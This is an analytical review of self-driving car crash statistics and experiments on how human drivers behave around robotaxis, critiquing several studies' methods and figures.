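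Minor contacts also contributed to the large share of rear-end collisions. Two of the 26 crashes damaged neither vehicle, and another only folded a mirror in slightly. Only two crashes injured anyone. About 60% of the impacts happened at a relative speed below 10 mph. The national figures leave out many of these contacts because they come from police records, and few people call the police about a tap on the bumper at a red light. Such taps mostly hit the rear of cars that are stopped or slowing.

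In the paper's more alarming comparison, the test cars had one crash per 42,000 miles, while conventional cars had one per 500,000 miles. The same difference in reporting explains this gap.

Later data allow a fairer comparison. Among the police-reportable crashes that IIHS counted, a driver hit a Waymo from behind in 13 of 64, or about 20%. The equivalent share for human-driven cars is about 11%. Waymo's share is still roughly double, but it had 40% fewer such crashes per mile. Favarò and colleagues' figure has held up reasonably well as a statement about shares, but it was never supported as a statement about risk.

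### Who hits whom

Rear-end collisions can indicate how well a group of cars avoids hitting the car ahead, even when the group's mileage is unknown. The method, which traffic researchers call quasi-induced exposure, assumes that drivers who hit the car ahead hit more or less whichever car happens to be there. The struck cars are then a rough sample of the traffic, so a group that strikes less often than it is struck is better than average at avoiding these collisions. For all human-driven cars together, the ratio of striking to struck is 1.

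*Where ADS Crashes Differ* applies the method to driverless cars from every company that files federal reports, using crashes from 2021 through 2024 that caused a visible injury, a tow or an airbag deployment. The driverless cars were the striking vehicle about once for every eight times they were struck, a ratio of 0.121 (95% interval 0.05 to 0.23). Without Waymo, which dominates the data, the ratio is 0.143, but so few crashes remain that the interval runs from 0 to 0.45.

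An older dataset gives nearly the same number. *A matched case-control analysis of autonomous vs human-driven vehicle accidents* (Abdel-Aty and Ding, 2024) counted 252 crashes in which a human driver hit a Level 4 car from behind and 67 in which the Level 4 car hit a human-driven one. The automated system was driving the Level 4 car in 64% of the first group and 28% of the second. It was therefore struck in about 161 crashes and did the striking in about 19, a striking-to-struck ratio of 0.12. When a person was driving the same kinds of cars, the figures were about 91 and 48, a ratio of 0.53. The two studies draw on some of the same reports, so they are not fully independent, but they classify the crashes in different ways.

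Waymo's own record shows the same pattern. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) covers 6.1 million miles of driving with test drivers aboard and lists only one collision in which Waymo's car ran into the car ahead. That collision happened only in simulation, after another driver cut in and braked immediately, apparently on purpose.

If self-driving cars brake in ways that lead other drivers to hit them, they will be struck more than their share, and the ratio will make them look better than they are. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* finds no sign of such braking, because self-driving cars in rear-end crashes were stationary at impact less often than human-driven ones (52% against 65%). But a car hit partway through an unexpected stop is still moving, so abrupt braking could produce this difference, and crash rates by type are a better check.

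### Waymo's crashes by type

Kusano and colleagues calculated those rates for Waymo's first 56.7 million driverless miles, through January 2025. They sorted crashes into eleven groups, based on categories already used in human crash databases. For each group, they calculated how many crashes human drivers would have had over the same distance, using police records and state mileage figures for similar vehicles on similar roads in the same places. They compared Waymo's crashes with these human figures separately for crashes involving any reported injury, an airbag deployment, and a suspected serious injury or worse.

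Collisions between vehicles at intersections fell the most. Waymo had 96% fewer of these with an injury (95% interval 87 to 99%) and 91% fewer with an airbag deployment (76 to 98%). Injury crashes with cyclists, motorcyclists and pedestrians also fell by a statistically significant amount, as did single-vehicle crashes and secondary crashes, which follow from an earlier collision between other vehicles. The IIHS study had only three cyclist crashes, too few to draw conclusions about. Front-to-rear collisions showed no clear reduction in injury crashes. No group showed a significant increase.

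Waymo has since published counts based on more driving. For crashes in which any vehicle's airbag went off, they are:

| Crash type | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Difference | Share of expected crashes | Share of Waymo's crashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two vehicles at an intersection | 241 | 12 | −95% | 56% | 15% |
| Front to rear | 57 | 34 | −41% | 13% | 43% |
| Single vehicle | 54 | 0 | −100% | 13% | 0% |
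| Secondary crash | 30 | 19 | Not significant | 7% | 24% |
| Side to side | 23 | 3 | −87% | 5% | 4% |
| Head-on | 13 | 9 | Not significant | 3% | 11% |
| All others | 9 | 2 | −79% | 2% | 3% |

Front-to-rear collisions have become less frequent, but their share of crashes has more than tripled, from 13% to 43%, because the other types have largely disappeared. Favarò and colleagues suspected this pattern from 26 reports. The last column alone might give the impression that Waymo has a particular problem with rear-end collisions.

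The table is also relevant to the question of braking. Human drivers' front-to-rear crashes involve about as many striking cars as struck ones, so the car would have been hit from behind in roughly 28 of the 57 expected crashes. If Waymo's 34 crashes divide in the proportion that *Where ADS Crashes Differ* found, Waymo's cars were hit from behind in about 30 of them. On this rough estimate, drivers hit Waymos from behind, hard enough to set off an airbag, about as often as they hit human-driven cars, and the whole reduction comes from Waymos hitting the vehicle ahead less often. The IIHS figure for less severe crashes, 40% fewer, is more favorable but could be due to chance.

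A much better result for Waymo would be surprising, because a car waiting at a light can do little about the driver behind it. The estimate is consistent with self-driving cars causing some rear-end collisions by stopping where a person would not, and avoiding others by braking earlier and more gently. Experiments and trajectory data are needed to determine whether human drivers misjudge self-driving cars.

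Head-on and secondary crashes also depend heavily on what other people do. A driver who crosses the center line leaves the oncoming car little time to react, and a car that has just been hit may move in any direction. Waymo had fewer of both types of crash than expected, but there were too few crashes to rule out chance.

### Turning and crashing alone

Kusano and colleagues' results apply to one company, while *Where ADS Crashes Differ* includes other companies in its comparison of self-driving and human-driven crash types. It covers 828 self-driving crashes from 2021 through 2024. Nobody was in the driver's seat in 576 of them, and Waymo accounts for 79% of those 576. The data on human-driven crashes come from a national sample of police reports.

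Two types of crash made up a smaller share of the driverless cars' crashes than of human drivers' crashes. For turns across another vehicle's path, typically a left turn in front of oncoming traffic, the share was 0.23 to 0.46 times the human share, depending on which crashes counted as reportable. For single-vehicle crashes, it was 0.19 to 0.56 times. Both results agree with Waymo's crash rates, since a type whose rate falls by more than the average also becomes a smaller share of all crashes.

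The result for single-vehicle crashes is firmer than the result for turns across someone's path. A language model sorted the crashes by reading the companies' descriptions, and a check against the structured fields in the reports shows that it overcounted single-vehicle crashes, so correcting its errors would strengthen the result. The reports have no field that identifies a turn across someone's path, so the paper can only set limits on the error for those crashes. If every crash involving a left turn or a U-turn counted, the self-driving share would still be below the human share in most versions of the analysis, but it would be higher than the human share when the human sample is reweighted to resemble the roads where self-driving cars drive.

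The companies' wording also affects how crashes are coded. The recorded points of contact show that the self-driving car was the striking vehicle in 26 of the crashes used to test the model. From the companies' descriptions of those 26 crashes, the model identified it as the striking vehicle in only seven. The rear-end ratio of 0.121 is therefore based on the contact points. Studies that extract fault or responsibility from these descriptions are somewhat suspect.

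### Doors, reversing cars and hanging chains

Most crashes that companies report are much less serious than those in Waymo's table. *Crash Scenarios Involving Supervised Automation (Human Factors Concerns for L2-L5)* (Espeland, 2026) presents NHTSA's classification of 1,437 crashes that companies reported for light self-driving vehicles between July 2021 and June 2025. Analysts assigned each crash a type based on its description.

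Rear-end collisions made up 31% of crashes, half the share Favarò and colleagues reported. Sideswipes between vehicles going the same way made up 21%, and a mixed category, largely reversing accidents, made up another 20%. Crashes during turns across another vehicle's path accounted for 3%, and head-on collisions for 1%.

The self-driving car was the struck vehicle in 94% of the same-direction sideswipes. In about three quarters of the sideswipes with nobody in the driver's seat, it was stopped, parked or picking up a passenger. In one typical case, a rider opened a rear door on the traffic side and a passing SUV hit it. Such crashes hardly occurred while companies were testing without customers. They are a risk for any taxi, though a human driver can tell a passenger to wait.

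Reversing accidents are even more one-sided. The other vehicle backed into the self-driving car in 95% of them, often in a parking lot where a robotaxi was waiting for its passenger. (Police crash databases usually leave out private parking lots, which is one more reason why raw federal reports look unlike human crash records.)

In another 10% of the crashes, the self-driving car drove forward into something with no other vehicle involved. Three quarters of these crashes involved stationary objects: debris in the lane, speed bumps, automatic gate arms, and chains hung across parking lots. These objects are thin or low, or lie where a road user wouldn't expect them. In one case, debris lodged in a wheel well and caught fire. Few of these collisions do enough damage for a police report, which is why single-vehicle crashes are common in the federal file but almost absent from the table of airbag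 crashes.

Companies' towing practices can also create patterns in crash data. Across the whole federal file, *Where ADS Crashes Differ* counts 791 crashes in which only the self-driving car was towed and 159 in which the other vehicle was. Owners tow a self-driving car whenever its system can't resume driving, perhaps because a knock has shifted a sensor, so the gap doesn't mean that self-driving cars suffer five times the damage. An analyst who treats any tow as a sign of a serious crash will find reversing accidents ten times as common among driverless cars as among human drivers, but one who counts only the other vehicle's tows will find no reversing accidents.

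### Dusk, rain and turning

The most cited claim about when self-driving cars do badly comes from Abdel-Aty and Ding. They report in their abstract that crashes involving Level 4 cars are 5.25 times as frequent as human drivers' crashes at dawn or dusk, and 1.98 times as frequent when turning. In rain they are only 0.335 times as frequent, which seems to show a large advantage for self-driving cars.

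The study began with 2,100 crashes of automated vehicles (1,099 at Level 4 and 1,001 at Level 2) and about 35,100 crashes of human-driven vehicles in California. The ratios come from a smaller set, in which the researchers matched each of 548 Level 4 crashes in California with five crashes of human-driven vehicles. The matched crashes happened at the same location, or at a similar one within five miles, on the same day of the week and at the same time of day. The researchers then used a regression to estimate which features made a crash in each group more likely to be the one involving the self-driving car.

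Doctors use matched case-control studies to find the causes of disease. They compare patients with similar people who are healthy, and if smoking is more common among the patients, that is evidence that smoking raises the risk. Here the "patients" are self-driving cars that crashed and the "healthy" group consists of human drivers who also crashed. Abdel-Aty and Ding say plainly in their methods section that they are not comparing crashes with non-crashes. What the odds ratio measures is

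(self-driving crashes at dusk ÷ self-driving crashes at other times) ÷ (human crashes at dusk ÷ human crashes at other times).

Each of the four counts is a crash rate multiplied by the miles driven. Suppose human drivers have 4 crashes per million miles at all hours, while self-driving cars have 0.4 by day and 2.1 at dusk, and both do the same share of their driving at dusk. The odds ratio is then 2.1 ÷ 0.4, or 5.25, although self-driving cars crash about half as often per mile as people do at dusk. The ratio could also be 5.25 if self-driving cars were equally safe at all hours but did a much larger share of their driving at dusk than people do. Crash data alone can't distinguish either case from a real danger at dusk.

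The raw shares make the result look odder still:

| | All 2,100 automated crashes | The 548 matched Level 4 crashes | All human crashes | Odds ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dawn or dusk | 3.5% | 2.6% | 4.9% | 5.25 (2.55–10.79) |
| Turning | 8.8% | 10.8% | 10.5% | 1.99 (1.42–2.78) |
| Rain | 11.2% | 2.9% | 5.2% | 0.335 (0.195–0.577) |
| Fatal | 2.2% | 0.2% | 0.9% | 0.097 (0.057–0.164) |

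Compared with human drivers, automated vehicles had a smaller share of their crashes at dawn or dusk and a larger share in rain. The odds ratios suggest the opposite in both cases.

The 11.2% figure for rain is high because it includes Level 2 cars, which crashed in rain far more often than Level 4 cars did. The Level 2 crashes come from the whole country, whereas all the human crashes come from California, where it rains less than in most states. The matched set has no Level 2 cars, and only 2.9% of its Level 4 crashes happened in rain. This is below the human share, which agrees with the direction of the odds ratio. It doesn't show that self-driving cars handle rain well, because a company that keeps its test cars off the road on wet days would get the same result.

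The dusk figure reverses after matching. Only about 14 of the 548 Level 4 crashes (2.6%) happened at dawn or dusk, compared with 4.9% of all human crashes, yet the odds ratio is above 1. Unless the other variables in the model account for the change, the matched human crashes must have had a share even smaller than 2.6%. This could happen if test cars drove mainly in the middle of the day, because the human crashes matched to them would also be from those hours. Matching would then be correcting for a real difference in when the vehicles were driven.

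Crashes matched on time of day mostly happened in similar light, which leaves little information for estimating the effect of light. If two crashes happened at 6 p.m. on a Tuesday and only one is recorded as happening at dusk, the main reasons are that one happened in March and the other in June, or that a company and a police officer described the same light differently. The estimate depends on a few such differences among 14 crashes.

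Abdel-Aty and Ding's supplement defines turning to include a vehicle that has stopped inside an intersection and is preparing to turn. If another vehicle hits a self-driving car from behind while it waits there for a gap, the crash therefore counts as a turning crash. This may partly explain why their study finds an excess of turning crashes while *Where ADS Crashes Differ* finds few crashes involving a turn across another vehicle's path.

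The human and self-driving records may not describe the same party to a crash. In the supplement, 45% of human crashes are rear-end collisions, yet only 0.16% of the human-driven vehicles were stopped beforehand. In the national data, about 65% of human-driven cars in the same position were stopped. The most likely explanation is that the human records describe the movement of the driver who caused the crash, while the other records describe the self-driving car whatever its role. If so, every ratio for movement before the crash, including turning, compares human drivers who were at fault with self-driving cars that mostly were not at fault.

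Some of the published numbers also conflict with each other. The 548 crashes include one death, or 0.2%. With a single fatal case, the upper end of this type of model's 95% interval must be at least about 50 times the lower end, but in the published interval for fatal crashes it is three times the lower end. The study classes 24% of the 548 crashes as head-on, while NHTSA's analysts classed 1% of theirs that way.

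The supplement's exposure data don't solve the problem. The supplement lists the miles that automated cars drove in California each year, but doesn't break them down by light or weather. It also plots crash rates by weather, which appear to support the result for rain. However, those rates are divided by the total daily traffic on a road, so they don't account for how far self-driving cars drove in the wet.

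Abdel-Aty and Ding rightly call a direct comparison of the yearly crash totals "not viable". Self-driving cars had 150 crashes in 6.0 million miles in 2022, or 25 per million miles. Human drivers had 187,211 in 351 billion miles in 2019, or 0.53 per million (the supplement prints 0.05, an error of a factor of ten). The self-driving rate is nearly 50 times as high because the human figure includes only crashes with an injury or death, while the self-driving figure includes scratches. The same objection applies to the claim in their abstract. The figure for dusk is a reason to collect mileage by light conditions, but it is not a reliable measure of risk without that mileage.

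### Driver assistance and self-driving cars

Other researchers have looked for patterns in the reports without a comparison to human drivers. *Data-Driven Analysis of Crash Patterns in SAE Level 2 and Level 4* (Palit, Kumarasamy and Osman, 2025) applied k-means clustering to 2,380 federal records from 2021 through July 2024. This method divides records into a chosen number of groups so that the members of each group resemble one another. It produced four groups, one consisting mainly of Level 4 cars and three of Level 2 cars.

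The Level 4 crashes happened mainly in slow city traffic. The average speed limit was 28 mph, 47% of the crashes were at intersections, and in 40% the self-driving car had stopped beforehand. Typically, the self-driving car was damaged at the rear and the other vehicle at the front, and no airbag went off. The Level 2 crashes happened mainly on highways, while the car was going straight. Most of the cars were Teslas, and in the groups most clearly made up of highway crashes, their average speed was about 45 mph where the limits were 55 to 65. The damage tended to be at the front, from hitting either the car ahead or, especially on wet roads, a fixed object such as a barrier.

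In Level 2 crashes, the automated car is often the one that hits the other vehicle. Reporting rules make Level 2 crashes look more severe than Level 4 crashes, so the reports don't establish that they are more severe by nature. During those years, companies had to report a Level 2 crash only if it involved a death, a trip to the hospital, an airbag deployment, a tow, or a pedestrian or cyclist, while Level 4 companies had to report nearly every crash. Tesla's prominence is also partly due to reporting, because its cars send crash data to the company automatically, while other manufacturers may learn of a crash only when a customer complains.

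The clustering is crude because Palit and colleagues gave each category a number, so the algorithm treated types of weather or makes of car as if they were points along a line. The division between Level 2 and Level 4 would probably appear without this numbering, since the two differ in almost every respect, but the finer groups might not.

The second stage of the analysis, association rule mining, searches for features that occur together more often than chance would predict. It produced 9,165 rules. Two of the strongest are that roads are wet when it rains and that vehicles reported by Zoox are Toyotas. The second rule reflects Zoox's choice of test vehicle. The paper also infers that Jaguars are prone to rear-end collisions, but Waymo's fleet consisted largely of Jaguars, and a large fleet that drives in city traffic all day will account for many of the cars that are rear-ended.

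Palit and colleagues review earlier studies, including ones of 114, 251 and 1,193 Californian crashes, and several of them single out intersections. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because these studies use successive editions of the same state file. City driving also involves many intersections, and a minor rear-end collision at a red light counts as an intersection crash. Palit and colleagues take the pattern as a sign that Level 4 cars have difficulty at intersections. Waymo's 95% reduction in airbag crashes between vehicles at intersections suggests otherwise, at least for one company and for the most harmful collisions.

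Work zones are the other recurring factor. In Abdel-Aty and Ding's full dataset, 5.5% of automated vehicles' crashes happened at a work zone or the scene of an earlier incident, compared with 1.3% of human drivers' crashes. As with rain, most of the excess comes from Level 2 cars on highways. Among the 548 matched Level 4 crashes, the share was 1.8%, or about ten crashes.

An earlier study by Ding and colleagues modeled injury severity in 1,001 Level 2 and 548 Level 4 crashes, and found that Level 4 crashes were more likely to injure someone when they happened in work zones. If work-zone crashes were as rare in that sample, the finding depends on very few cases. Nearly all of the Level 4 driving in these data was also on city streets, where a work zone is usually a coned-off lane that cars pass slowly. The data barely cover freeway closures, where lanes shift and traffic moves at 65 mph.

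## How do people drive differently around self-driving cars?

In some experiments, people accepted smaller gaps in front of a car they believed was self-driving, and some evidence suggests they stop closer behind one. While moving, they follow self-driving cars about as closely as other cars, or slightly more closely. Most of the experiments involved fewer than 50 drivers. Crash records so far show no sign that these habits cause more collisions.

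Researchers look for changes in how people drive around self-driving cars because a self-driving car can contribute to a crash without driving badly. It may stop where a person would have gone, which surprises the driver behind. Its smooth driving may encourage that driver to follow more closely, and other people may cut in front because they trust it to brake. People might also drive more safely if they copy the long gaps that self-driving cars keep.

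### Wrong guesses about the car ahead

Drivers act on guesses about what the car ahead will do. Safe-D's *Preventing Crashes in Mixed Traffic with Automated and Human-Driven Vehicles*, a summary of an American university research project, gives the example of a stop sign, where an automated car may wait for three seconds while human drivers tend to roll through. A driver behind the automated car who is looking left for a gap in traffic may assume the car has gone, and rear-end it.

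Hu, Zheng and colleagues (2023) found in *Autonomous Vehicle's Impact on Traffic* that Waymo's cars took longer than human drivers to respond to changes in the traffic ahead. A driver who expects the self-driving car in front to start promptly may start moving before it does.

The idea that surprise causes crashes goes back to the first Californian reports. Dixit, Chand and Nair (2016), in *Autonomous Vehicles*, reviewed 12 crashes from September 2014 to February 2016 and held the other driver at fault in 11. They thought that most of those 11 drivers had expected the test car to behave differently. In the one crash that was the test car's fault, its software had wrongly predicted that another vehicle would give way.

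This interpretation comes from short reports with no comparison group, and human drivers also often rear-end other human-driven cars. Waymo's cars now get rear-ended about as often as human-driven cars, or somewhat less often, so surprise has not made these collisions noticeably more common overall.

### Following a self-driving car

Following time is the number of seconds between the rear of one vehicle and the front of the next passing the same point. If two cars can brake equally hard, it is also roughly how long the second driver has to hit the brakes after the first one does. (Some studies measure from front to front or center to center, which adds a car's length, so their figures are comparable only within a study.)

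Much of the evidence comes from recordings that self-driving companies have published. The cars' sensors track every vehicle nearby, so researchers can compare people following the self-driving car with people following one another. Hu and colleagues selected 274 cases of a human driver behind a Waymo, 1,032 of a human behind another human, and 196 of a Waymo behind a human. Each case lasted at most 20 seconds, and the researchers excluded lane changes, traffic signals and large vehicles.

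The Waymos kept the longest following times. Based on the curves Hu and colleagues fitted, the median was about 3.5 seconds for Waymo's cars and 2.7 for people. *Crash Risk Assessment in a Mixed Traffic Environment* (Rajia, Naka and colleagues, 2025) also found that self-driving cars kept larger gaps, using recordings from Waymo and Lyft, a ride-hailing company that used to have its own self-driving program. People behind a Waymo kept about the same following time as people behind a human driver. The only clear difference was that people behind a Waymo left less room when stopped.

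Hu and colleagues also calculated time to collision, which is the gap between the two vehicles divided by the speed at which it is closing. It was below two seconds most often when a person was following a Waymo, in nearly 10% of the measurements. They conclude that people drive more dangerously behind a self-driving car.

A short time to collision is less serious at low speed, though. Two cars creeping toward a red light can be two seconds from touching when a light press of the brake would stop the second one. Hu and colleagues therefore also calculated the braking needed to avoid a collision:

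required braking = (closing speed)² / gap

Values above 3.35 m/s² counted as dangerous. Both measures reached dangerous levels in 0.28% of measurements behind Waymos and 0.19% behind human drivers. The 274 recordings last at most 20 seconds each, so 0.28% is at most about 15 seconds of driving in total, and a few drivers could account for the whole difference.

In a 2022 analysis of Waymo recordings by Wen, Cui and Jian, drivers followed self-driving cars slightly more closely than they followed other cars. The average gap was 2.23 seconds behind self-driving cars and 2.38 seconds behind others, according to the review in *Calibration of car-following models of human driven vehicles interacting with automated vehicles* (Reddy, Hoogendoorn and Farah, 2026). At 50 km/h, that is a difference of about two meters.

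In *Impact of Autonomous Vehicles on the Car-Following Behaviour of Human Drivers*, Zhang, Masoud and Masoud found that following times were shorter and less variable behind Lyft's self-driving cars than behind human-driven cars. Part of their comparison group came from NGSIM, a set of recordings of Californian roads from the mid-2000s. Their statistical model accounts for the source of the data, but every self-driving car came from the Lyft set. They also tried to keep only the driving in which the person behind knew they were following a self-driving car. If the following time changed for no visible reason, they assumed that the driver had just recognized the self-driving car and dropped everything before that moment, but they had no way to check this assumption.

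People may leave a shorter following time behind self-driving cars even if they don't treat them differently from other cars. Jiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond behavioural change*, tested three other explanations on Lyft's recordings. The cars behind self-driving vehicles may have been in a different phase of following when they were recorded, the self-driving cars may have varied their speed less, and they may have differed from human drivers in their general style. All three contributed to the shorter following times. For example, a driver may follow a car more closely because its speed is steady, without knowing that a computer is driving it.

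The published recordings may also not represent how the cars normally drive. *Can the Waymo Open Motion Dataset Support Realistic Behavioral Modeling?* (2025) compares the time between successive cars setting off from a traffic light in Waymo's public data and in separate recordings from Phoenix. In the Phoenix recordings, self-driving cars followed the car ahead by almost exactly two seconds, less than the lowest value in the public data. The public data had only 73 cases of a human driver setting off behind a self-driving car.

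### Smoothness or appearance?

Experiments can separate the effect of how a car drives from the effect of knowing whether it is self-driving. In 2019, Rahmati and colleagues ran such an experiment on a Texas test track. *Characterizing Human–Automated Vehicle Interactions* (Zhang and Talebpour, 2024) describes the experiment and reanalyzes its data. Three cars drove in a line. The second car reproduced either a real human driver's speed or the smoother speed an automated controller would have chosen in the same traffic. Nine people took turns driving the third car, with five different speed patterns, and nobody told them which version they were following.

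The drivers drove more smoothly behind the automated version. Mahdinia and colleagues analyzed the same runs and found that speed varied 18.8% less and acceleration 23.5% less, according to a summary by Reddy and colleagues. Zhang and Talebpour found that drivers also became more predictable, most clearly in the distance they kept. These changes should make rear-end crashes less likely. But the automated speeds came from a formula, and a robotaxi that brakes for a false alarm wouldn't have the same effect.

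In *Field experiments on longitudinal characteristics of human driver behavior*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2020) tested whether being able to recognize a self-driving car changes how people follow it. Ten drivers made 14 runs each at up to 60 km/h. When the self-driving car looked like any other, they followed it as they would a human-driven car. When they could recognize it, some followed more closely, some hung back and some didn't change. The researchers called the first two groups "AV-believers" and "AV-skeptics", but they sorted people by how they drove, so the names are guesses about why they drove that way. Sorting ten drivers this way would produce a closer group and a more distant one even if the differences were random.

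In the largest of these experiments, Reddy and colleagues put 47 people in a driving simulator at Delft University of Technology. Each person made four drives, meeting cars that looked either self-driving or ordinary and drove in either an automated or a human style. At the end of each drive, they followed a car along a single-lane road for about six minutes. That car's speed didn't depend on the style, so any effect of style came from what the driver had seen earlier on the route.

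The researchers then fitted a standard equation, the Intelligent Driver Model, to each drive. In this model, a driver aims for a gap of

s₀ + T × v + v × Δv / (2√(ab))

where s₀ is the gap at a standstill, T the following time the driver wants, v the driver's speed and Δv the closing speed. The last two constants, a and b, are the driver's maximum acceleration and comfortable braking. A self-driving appearance reduced s₀ by about 1.5 meters and had no reliable effect on T. At 50 km/h, 1.5 meters is worth about a tenth of a second.

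The result for s₀, the gap drivers leave when stopped, barely reaches statistical significance, and a simpler test across the four conditions found no difference. Hu and colleagues found the same result on real streets, which makes it more believable. Practice had a larger effect than the lead vehicle's appearance, since people stopped more than two meters closer on their second drive than on their first, whichever vehicle they were following. Stopping too close at a red light mostly leads to minor damage, such as scratched bumpers.

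Drivers may also copy the gaps they see around them. Reddy and colleagues describe a simulator experiment by de Zwart, Kamphuis and Cleij in which unmarked automated cars kept short following times. The human drivers' median following time fell from 2.09 seconds with no automated cars to 1.70 when half the traffic was automated and to 1.35 when all of it was automated. Aramrattana, Fu and Selpi simulated automated cars that left long gaps. Drivers' average following time rose from 3 seconds to 3.5 on the main highway but fell from 2.3 to 1.3 near on-ramps, where traffic was heavier. Drivers who copied today's robotaxis would probably leave longer gaps, but most drivers rarely encounter one.

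### Cutting in

The best evidence that people take advantage of self-driving cars comes from a road test in the Netherlands, reported in *Behavioral adaptations of human drivers interacting with automated vehicles* (Soni, Reddy and colleagues, 2022). The "self-driving" car was a Toyota Prius with a fake sensor on the roof and a sticker on the side. A professional driver held the bottom of the steering wheel when the car was supposed to be driving itself. The same person drove in every run, so any change in other people's behavior came from what they believed about the car.

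Eighteen men drove their own cars along a quiet three-kilometer road. After a practice run, they met the Prius three times as an ordinary car and six times as a self-driving one. First they waited at the roadside while it approached at 40 km/h, and signaled by hand the last moment they would pull out in front of it. Then they followed it and overtook it when it slowed down.

Drivers accepted significantly smaller gaps in front of the "self-driving" car, and after overtaking it they pulled back in closer to its front bumper. Their following time didn't change on average, since half of them followed it more closely and half less closely. They also didn't pass closer to its side or overtake at a different speed. So their behavior changed only where the other car would have had to brake to prevent a collision, as one would expect if they were relying on its caution.

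Before the last three self-driving runs, half the participants read that the car drove very safely and could predict what others would do. The other half read that it sometimes failed to detect its surroundings. In the first group, the smallest gap participants would accept fell from an average of 8.8 seconds to 7.6, a drop of about 14 meters at 40 km/h. In the second group, it hardly changed, from 6.7 seconds to 6.5. The comparison between the groups is weak because they had differed by two seconds before they read anything. The participants were also far from typical, since two thirds had a master's degree or a doctorate. They signaled their decisions by hand, so a wrong judgment put them in no danger.

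Other experiments have produced conflicting evidence about whether the effect exists. Soni and colleagues cite a German simulator study by Trende and colleagues in which 17 drivers under time pressure were more willing to pull out in front of a self-driving car. But *In the driver's mind* (2024) reports an overtaking experiment in which people behaved the same whether or not the oncoming car was self-driving, even though they knew which it was. The paper cites three other studies that found no effect, and suggests that people accept smaller gaps only when researchers have told them how the car behaves.

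That explanation doesn't quite fit the Dutch test, where the gaps were already smaller before anyone read a description. The type of maneuver may also matter, because an approaching car can do a lot to help a driver who pulls out too late, but much less to help one driving straight at it in the wrong lane.

*Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles* (Alhuraish, Wang and Zhou, 2026) looked for the same behavior in real traffic. In 25,906 Waymo recordings of about nine seconds each, it found 706 cases of a driver cutting in front of the Waymo and 3,172 of a driver cutting in front of another human driver. The median gap was 7.58 meters in front of the Waymo and 9.57 meters in front of human drivers. The difference remained among cases at similar speeds.

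| Gap when the other car cut in | In front of the Waymo | In front of a human driver |
|---|---|---|
| Under 5 m | 9.1% | 14.4% |
| 5 to 10 m | 58.9% | 37.4% |
| 10 m or more | 32.0% | 48.2% |

The closest and most dangerous cut-ins were less common in front of the Waymo. The paper also describes drivers as approaching it at a higher "closing speed", but it defines the speed difference as the speed of the car cutting in minus that of the car behind, so a positive figure means the car in front is pulling away. The paper reports that the gap was not closing in 91.4% of the cases involving the Waymo.

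Some of the measurements can't be right. For the Waymo, the smallest distance between the two cars during the lane change has a median of 12.1 meters. That is larger than the median gap when the other car entered the lane, which is impossible because both were measured during the same maneuver. The median lane change also lasted only 0.6 seconds, just above the minimum the software accepted, while the lane change in the paper's worked example took 2.5 seconds. Alhuraish and colleagues recommend that self-driving cars allow an extra two meters for cut-ins, but these figures are too unreliable to support a specific distance. Their data also don't show whether people cut in front of Waymos more often than in front of other cars.

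### If the car always gives way

Alhuraish and colleagues connect their result to a game theory argument about pedestrians by Adam Millard-Ball, an urban planning researcher. He starts from the fact that pedestrians normally give way to cars partly because they can't be sure the driver will stop.

Suppose a pedestrian gains b by crossing ahead of a car, loses C if it hits them, and neither gains nor loses by waiting. If the driver gives way with probability p, crossing is worth on average

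p × b − (1 − p) × C

This is positive only if p is greater than C / (b + C). If a collision is 10,000 times as bad as a short wait, the pedestrian should cross only when at least 99.99% sure that the driver will stop. Pedestrians can rarely be that sure about a human driver, so most of them wait.

If a self-driving car always gives way, a pedestrian gets the benefit of crossing without the risk of being hit, so the harm a collision would cause no longer affects the decision. The pedestrian's best choice is to cross every time, and the same reasoning applies to a driver deciding whether to cut in. As more people learn that self-driving cars always give way, the cars spend more of their time waiting.

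If self-driving cars always stopped in time, the behavior described so far would cause delays but no crashes. Crashes could increase if people sometimes wrongly expect a car to stop. A car at 50 km/h that brakes at 7 m/s² needs about 14 meters to stop after its brakes take hold, however cautious its software is. Someone might step out closer than that, or mistake a human-driven car for a self-driving one. The self-driving car might also stop in time and get hit from behind.

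The extra risks people take around self-driving cars increase collisions only if they outweigh the cars' better reactions. As an invented example, if people step in front of human drivers in 1 of every 100 encounters, and 1 in 1,000 of those drivers fails to stop, there are 10 collisions per million encounters. If people step in front of self-driving cars 30 times as often, but the cars fail to stop only once in 100,000 times, there are 3 collisions per million encounters. If the cars fail once in 10,000 times, there are 30.

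Xuan Di, Xu Chen and Eric Talley apply similar reasoning to how carefully people drive and how liability law should respond. A simple version assumes that two vehicles crash only if both drivers make a mistake. If one driver is careful a fraction x of the time and the other a fraction y, the chance of a crash is (1 − x) × (1 − y). Suppose the second driver is careful 90% of the time and is replaced by a system that is careful 99% of the time. The first driver's attention then prevents only a tenth as many crashes. That gives the first driver less reason to pay attention, but the risk of a crash still falls unless he or she makes at least ten times as many mistakes. Making careless drivers pay for the damage restores some of their incentive to be careful.

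People can't easily adjust their attention for each car they meet, so a driver who grows careless around robotaxis will probably be careless around other people too. Any resulting crashes between two human drivers wouldn't appear in robotaxi companies' statistics. This effect must be tiny at present because so few self-driving cars are on the road, but it would be hard to detect even if it grew.

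Crash data give little support to the idea that people make self-driving cars less safe by taking advantage of them. If they did, crashes with vehicles that merge into self-driving cars or cross their path should be common, but Waymo's cars have far fewer sideswipes and intersection collisions per mile than human drivers. People may still be taking advantage of the cars, and we can't tell from a crash rate whether the reduction would have been larger if they weren't.

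Most of the experiments with pedestrians and cyclists that Soni and colleagues review used photographs, animations or virtual reality, so participants were in no physical danger from the cars. In one, by Vlakveld and colleagues, cyclists who had the right of way gave it up to automated cars more often after reading something negative about them. In another, positive information made cyclists trust the cars more. Both results suggest that what people have heard about the cars affects how willing they are to go first. The experiments don't show how often people on real streets step or ride in front of a robotaxi. Waymo's cars have had fewer injury crashes with pedestrians and cyclists than human drivers would have had over the same distance, so any extra risks people take around the cars haven't outweighed the cars' better reactions.

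### Markings and familiarity

Marking a self-driving car could help other drivers anticipate its long pauses, but it could also help them choose which car to cut off. The evidence on whether marking changes behavior is mixed. Zhao and colleagues found differences in behavior only when drivers could recognize the car, and Reddy and colleagues found that the car's appearance affected stopping distance. In a highway simulation cited by Soni and colleagues, Fuest and colleagues found that an explicit marking changed neither how people drove nor what they reported. Studies of pedestrians and cyclists have also produced conflicting results. The question has little practical importance for robotaxis, because people can already recognize them by the sensors on their roofs.

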